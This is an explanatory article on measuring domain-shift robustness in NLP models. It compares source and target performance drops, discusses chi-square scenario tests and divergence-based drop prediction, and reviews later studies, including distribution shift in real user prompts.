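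Freezing a language model's embeddings during fine-tuning, which takes little extra computation, reduced the drop in sentiment analysis. The embeddings are a table that holds a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and fine-tuning normally adjusts this table. Fine-tuning on book reviews, for example, would adjust the vector for "gripping" but give no direct training for "legroom". Freezing the table prevents such uneven changes. With RoBERTa-base in sentiment analysis, the in-domain score stayed at 95.1, while the average drop fell from 3.5 to 3.0 points and the worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0. In natural language inference, the average drop fell by 0.4 points, partly because the in-domain score also fell, and the worst drops rose slightly.

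Label proportions affected the worst drops more than the average drop. Calderon and colleagues rebuilt the question-answering data with each domain's original share of unanswerable questions, which ranged from 5% to 40%. DeBERTa-large's worst source drop rose from 6.3 to 17.7 points, while its average drop rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Its in-domain score also rose by five points, which suggests something went wrong in its training on the balanced data. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern without this complication, with its worst source drop rising from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its average drop from 0.3 to 0.5. Domains with many unanswerable questions are harder, so unequal shares widen the differences between in-domain scores, but these differences cancel out in the average drop.

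### Later comparisons

It is fairer to test anchoring by fine-tuning and prompting the same model. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, where the task was to sort climate-reporting paragraphs into four categories such as governance and strategy. Their source was 1,000 labelled paragraphs from company reports, and their target was 593 short example disclosures. They fine-tuned four open LLMs of 8 to 32 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also prompted the same models with eight random examples from the source.

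Averaging Li and colleagues' scores over those four models, with the same category definitions in the prompt, gives these results in F1 points:

| Method | Company reports (source) | Example disclosures (target) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| Eight random examples | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 71.8 | 67.3 |

Fine-tuning beats few-shot prompting by 11 points in-domain, but by only about 1.4 points on the target domain. Retrieving examples similar to each test paragraph also helped mainly in-domain. Across eleven LLMs, one such method gained 8.0 points in-domain and 0.5 on the target domain, while random examples gained 2.9 and 2.3. These results come from one pair of corpora. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable result for artificial languages, which let the researchers fully control the data. Fine-tuning was better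 than in-context learning within the training distribution and equal to it outside. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly than fine-tuning when the data is matched.

Models still transferred poorly across domains in aspect-based sentiment analysis. In *From Annotation to Adaptation*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on SemEval, MAMS and Twitter data, then tested them on synthetic feedback from volunteers at sports events. F1 for finding aspects fell from 82 to 39 for Mistral and from 86 to 34 for Llama. Fine-tuning on 96 pieces of sports feedback instead gave 55 and 54, which makes the target drops 16 and 20 points. Prompting the original models with a few examples from the sports feedback gave 51 and 49, well above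 the models fine-tuned on other domains. With a fixed set of generic examples, Mistral scored 29, below its version fine-tuned on other domains, and Llama scored 40, above its equivalent.

By late 2026, LLMs without demonstrations had nearly matched small models tested on the dataset they were fine-tuned on, in at least one task. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on ten social-media datasets in five languages, using four emotion labels. It scored 70.6 on average. A small multilingual model scored 71.7 when fine-tuned on the dataset under test and 55.3 when fine-tuned on one of the others. On eight of the datasets, a second small model, XLM-EMO, scored 69.0 and 59.6 under the same two conditions, and GPT-6 Luna scored 68.0. An LLM without demonstrations has no source domain and so no source drop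 or target drop, but GPT-6 Luna's scores still varied greatly between datasets. The fine-tuned models scored about 21 points higher than it did on the largest dataset, GoEmotions, and at least 14 points higher on a German one. Piccolo and colleagues caution that its advantage over XLM-EMO models fine-tuned on other datasets may not extend to new ones.

Fine-tuned models do better on new datasets when their training data come from many sources. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), an LLM with 4 billion parameters was trained on a range of hate-speech datasets and generally beat the same base model, prompted without examples, on datasets left out of its training. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), Italian medical models beat their earlier versions, prompted with four examples, on six datasets absent from their training, though by much less than on the datasets used in training.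 The public version of XLM-EMO, already trained on emotion data in 19 languages, averaged 61.6 on the eight datasets on which Piccolo and colleagues tested it. Further fine-tuning on a single dataset lowered its average on the others to 59.6.

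## What the two drops show about evaluating generalization

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* concludes from its scores that a large source drop often means the target domain is harder, not that the model has failed to generalize.

The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuned models in question generation. The in-domain difference (IDD) explains 96% of the variation in the source drop but only 2% of the variation in the target drop. Cross-domain scores have a correlation of 0.95 with in-domain scores on the target (TT) and −0.28 with in-domain scores on the source (SS). The score of a model trained and tested on history passages is therefore a very good guide to how a model trained on geography will do on history, while the geography model's score on its own domain is a poor guide.

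With six domains, the requirement that source and target differ is enough to give SS and TT a correlation of −0.2. A cross-domain score that has a correlation of 0.95 with TT will therefore have a correlation of about −0.19 with SS. So the negative correlation with SS doesn't mean that doing well on the source domain hurts a model on other domains.

### What a high percentage can hide

Suppose that the source domain has no effect at all, so that ST equals TT plus some chance variation ε. Then

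SD = SS − (TT + ε) = IDD − ε

TD = TT − (TT + ε) = −ε

The source drop now follows IDD automatically. With six domains whose in-domain scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance variation of 0.6 points, IDD explains 96% of the variation in the source drop and none of the variation in the target drop. Question generation shows almost exactly this pattern. That fits the claim that the source hardly matters in question generation, but the percentage alone is not enough to establish the claim.

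The percentage of variation explained does not measure the average drop. If every change of domain lowered the model's score by a further ten points, IDD would still explain 96% of the variation in the source drop, although the model would be doing badly on every new domain. For question generation, the average drop of about 0.1 points rules this out.

The worst drops give a more direct check. No shift in a task has a target drop larger than the worst one, so if the worst source drop is larger still, the excess must come from IDD. In question generation, T5-large has a worst source drop of 4.3 points and a worst target drop of 1.2, so at least 3.1 points of that source drop come from the target domain being harder. The table shows the same subtraction for RoBERTa-large and, in the writing tasks, for T5-large.

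| Task | Worst source drop | Part that must come from a harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Question generation | 4.3 | At least 3.1 |
| Question answering | 6.0 | At least 3.5 |
| Summarization | 4.6 | At least 2.0 |
| Natural language inference | 4.8 | At least 1.9 |
| Title generation | 6.8 | At least 1.7 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 35.3 | At least 2.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 13.9 | No minimum |

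The true parts may be larger than these minimums. Difficulty must account for more than half of the worst source drop in the two tasks built from Wikipedia. In the other five tasks, the worst drops don't show whether difficulty accounts for more than half.

Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the clear exception. RoBERTa-large's worst target drop is 32.4 points. A harder target domain cannot explain this drop, but different annotation guidelines may. GPT-4's worst target drop on its three domains is 6.9 points.

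### The target drop also depends on difficulty

The target drop still depends partly on difficulty. For fine-tuned models in title generation, its correlation with IDD is −0.78, so IDD explains about 61% of its variation. The correlation is negative because the target drop tends to be larger when the target is easier.

One possible reason is that some domains are easy only for a model trained on them. If customers reviewing one type of product keep using the same few titles, a model trained on their reviews can learn those titles and score well, while a model trained on other reviews has no chance to learn them. The domain then has a high TT and a large target drop.

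Selecting hard target domains for a benchmark therefore exaggerates the source drop. In a task like title generation, it would also make the target drop look smaller than it is across all domains.

### Counting the scenarios

Calderon and colleagues also counted how often the Classic, Observed, Unobserved and No Challenge scenarios occurred, and ran a chi-square test on the counts. The test measures how far the counts depart from what a null hypothesis predicts, which here is that all six orderings of SS, TT and ST are equally likely. ST is lowest in two of the six orderings, highest in two, and in the middle in two, once below SS and once below TT.

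This null is different from the hypothesis that the source domain makes no difference. Under that hypothesis, if the domains clearly differ in difficulty, ST is close to TT and falls above or below it by chance, while SS is far from both and is equally often higher or lower. About a quarter of the shifts then fall into each scenario.

| Scenario | All six orderings equally likely | No effect of source, unequal difficulty |
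|---|---|---|
| Classic | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Observed | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Unobserved | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| No Challenge | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The six orderings would be equally likely if the source had no effect, all domains were equally hard, and chance variation was similar in all three scores. The test could therefore reject the null just because some domains are harder than others, which nobody doubts. If no model lost anything from the change of domain and 180 shifts split evenly, 45 to a scenario, the chi-square statistic would be 22.5. That is well above the 7.8 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the test would still reject the null.

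For the same reason, an Observed share above one sixth is not remarkable unless it exceeds a quarter, because unequal difficulty alone can produce shares up to that size. A Classic share well above a third would be better evidence of real harm, since neither hypothesis predicts it.

A chi-square test also assumes independent observations, and shifts that share domains are not independent. Six domains make 30 shifts but have only six in-domain scores, and each score is used in ten shifts. One unlucky training run can therefore change the scenario of all ten. A shift and its reverse also cannot both be Observed, because each would need its target to be the harder domain. Counting the same 180 pairs again for every model makes the dependence worse. If ten models behaved identically, counting them all would multiply the statistic by ten, to 225, without adding any domains.

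A better test would hold the target domain fixed and compare the model trained on it with the models trained on other domains. If the source domain had no effect, the model trained on the target should come first for about one of the six targets, regardless of how hard the targets are.

### Challenge sets

The size of IDD on a challenge set is usually unknown because most such sets come without training data. If a model drops 20 points on one, it may have learned patterns that work only in its source domain, or the questions may be hard enough that any model would drop that much.

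Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the shifts in earlier NLP studies were commonly too easy for an accurate evaluation of robustness. They built BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets covering five tasks, to provide clearer and more difficult shifts. The question generation result supports their argument, because an average drop of 0.1 points leaves very little difference between models to measure. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, conclude that robustness in NLP is unresolved and that some ways of measuring it need reassessment.

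The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "challenging" can mean that models score low or that they lose a lot of performance when trained on a different domain from the one they are tested on. A benchmark made of shifts with large target drops would not need hard questions to be challenging in the second sense. Like WILDS, though, it could not show how common such shifts are.

### Predicting a drop without labels

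A company that wants to use its book-review classifier on airline reviews would like to know how much performance it will lose before paying anyone to label airline reviews. It already has SS, so predicting ST amounts to predicting the source drop. To do that, it has to predict both the target drop and IDD, which require different information.

The usual starting point is a domain divergence, a number for how different two bodies of text are. Calderon and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, such as the word frequencies of two domains, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

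JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

where the sums run over all words w. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the domains have no word in common. For a toy vocabulary of two words, suppose "gripping" makes up 90% of one domain and "legroom" 10%, and the other domain has the reverse. M is then 50% for each word, and the divergence is about 0.53.

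For fine-tuned models in sentiment analysis, this divergence has a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop, accounting for 53% of its variation, and 0.43 with the source drop, accounting for 18%. Much of this difference comes from the symmetry of the divergence, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for treating the target drop as the truer measure of domain shift.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence from books to airlines is the same as from airlines to books, while IDD changes sign. Over a full set of ordered pairs, the two must therefore have a covariance of exactly zero. Since SD = TD + IDD, the divergence has the same covariance with both drops:

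Cov(JSD, SD) = Cov(JSD, TD) + Cov(JSD, IDD) = Cov(JSD, TD)

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If the published figures are ordinary linear correlations over all ordered pairs, the target drop has the higher correlation only because it varies less. The ratio of 0.73 to 0.43 would mean that the source drop's standard deviation is about 1.7 times the target drop's. Any symmetric measure, good or bad, would show the same ratio.

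A symmetric divergence has the same value in both directions of a shift, so it can't be used to predict which direction will have the larger source drop. It also compares only the texts, so it would miss a difference in how two datasets label the same sentences. The 0.73 correlation may depend heavily on the ten shifts that involve airlines. If those ten have both high divergences and large drops, they could produce a strong correlation even if divergence were unrelated to the drop among the Amazon products.

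Methods that use the model's behaviour on the target have a better chance of detecting difficulty. In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé studied three families of methods for predicting a performance drop without target labels. H-divergence, like Jensen-Shannon, measures the distance between two domains, in this case by how easily a classifier can tell source texts from target texts. Reverse classification accuracy uses the model's predictions on the target to train a second model, which is then scored on labelled source data. Confidence measures use the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. The last two depend on how the model handles the target texts, so they can in principle reflect the target's difficulty as well as its distance from the source.

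Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, set the easier goal of only ranking domains by model accuracy. They used tweets from 15 American cities, to be classified as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. They trained or prompted a base model on one domain, then had a second model predict which of the base model's answers in the other domains were wrong. They used the share of predicted errors to estimate accuracy in each domain.

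They scored the resulting order by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one. Gemma-3-12B was the best second model for the cities, averaging 0.635, but it averaged −0.015 on the Amazon categories, no better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B was the best on the Amazon categories, at 0.392, and averaged 0.625 on the cities, which makes it the safer choice of the two.

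Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets largely to how much the true accuracies vary across domains. The standard deviation was 2.8 points for the cities but only 1.5 for the Amazon categories, so small estimation errors could easily reorder the categories. When they artificially widened the gaps between domains, the rank correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Sampling error probably limits the results too. The city dataset has just over 14,000 tweets, or just over 900 per city, so an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Around a fifth of the measured variance between cities could therefore be due to chance.

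Even a perfect ranking of this kind would order the targets by ST, which is the same as ordering them by source drop when the source is fixed. The classifier may need local training data for a city at the bottom of the list, or that city's offensive tweets may be hard for any classifier to recognize. A company could therefore use the ranking to predict where its classifier will perform poorly, but not to decide where buying labels would help.

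### Which drop to report

Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report both drops over many shifts, and to prefer the target drop if they can report only one. Reporting both is sound advice if researchers give the individual drops or their spread, since the two averages are identical over a full set of shifts. Publishing SS, TT and ST for every pair would be even better, because readers could then calculate whatever they needed.

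Preferring the target drop makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how much accuracy is lost by training on the wrong domain. It makes less sense for a company that has promised its customers 90% accuracy. If accuracy falls from 94% to 85%, the company has broken that promise, whether or not a model trained on airline reviews would have done better. The source drop shows the company this problem, and the target drop becomes relevant afterwards, when the company decides whether to collect airline reviews.

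The target drop is also harder to obtain, since it needs a target model trained on plenty of well-labelled data, which people worried about domain shift lack. An LLM needs only a few demonstrations from the target domain. Without demonstrations, however, neither drop is defined, and comparing the LLM's scores across domains again raises the problem of telling a hard domain from an unfamiliar one.

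### Shifts in real user prompts

Work on LLMs has since moved from labelled tasks to the prompts people send. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took the first prompt and answer from each of 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. They divided these by time, by user group (how early people joined and how much they wrote) and by region, which gave 192 combinations of training and test data. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets.

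Prompts like these have no answer key to measure accuracy against, so each model was compared with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test group. Both answered 100 test prompts per combination, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. The oracle trains on target data, which makes it a reference point close to TT. Because both models answer the same prompts, a harder set does not by itself favour either one.

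The table also gives MAUVE scores, which measure how similar two collections of text are. Lower scores mean a larger shift, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| Type of shift | MAUVE | Oracle wins (loss rate) | Oracle loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as an average loss of 73%. This figure is a loss rate, not a drop, and its neutral value is above zero. If training on the target group made no difference, the oracle would win as often as it lost. For shifts over time, that would mean a loss rate of about 41%, and the observed rate is 44%. The loss rate also counts a slightly better answer as much as a far better one.

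The oracle for shifts over time is a weak reference as well. It trains on data from all months up to and including the test month, so in the last of the twelve periods only about a twelfth of its training data comes from the target month. This resembles the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS and probably understates the performance loss. The oracles for user groups and regions train entirely on the target group, which may explain part of the jump from 44% to almost 90%.

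It is unlikely to explain all of it. User groups show the mildest measured shift, yet the models trained on other groups won only 2% of their comparisons. Both competing models start from the same base model and learn from answers by the same family of OpenAI models, so such a one-sided result needs another explanation. One possible explanation is near-duplicate prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they also found that heavy users tend to resend the same template with small changes, so an oracle trained on a group's prompts may have seen almost the same prompt before the test. Among the regions, some of the shift may be a change of language, since one of the Paris prompts they print is in French despite the restriction to English.

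A control experiment would help separate these causes. It would compare two models trained on different users from the same group, using prompts from one model's users. If that model also won nearly 90% of the time, the advantage would come from familiarity with particular users, not from the difference between groups. Seegmiller and Preum provide a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Among the regions, at least, the loss rate does vary with the measured shift. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons on prompts from California, compared with the regional average of 88%, and MAUVE for that pair was an unusually high 0.54.
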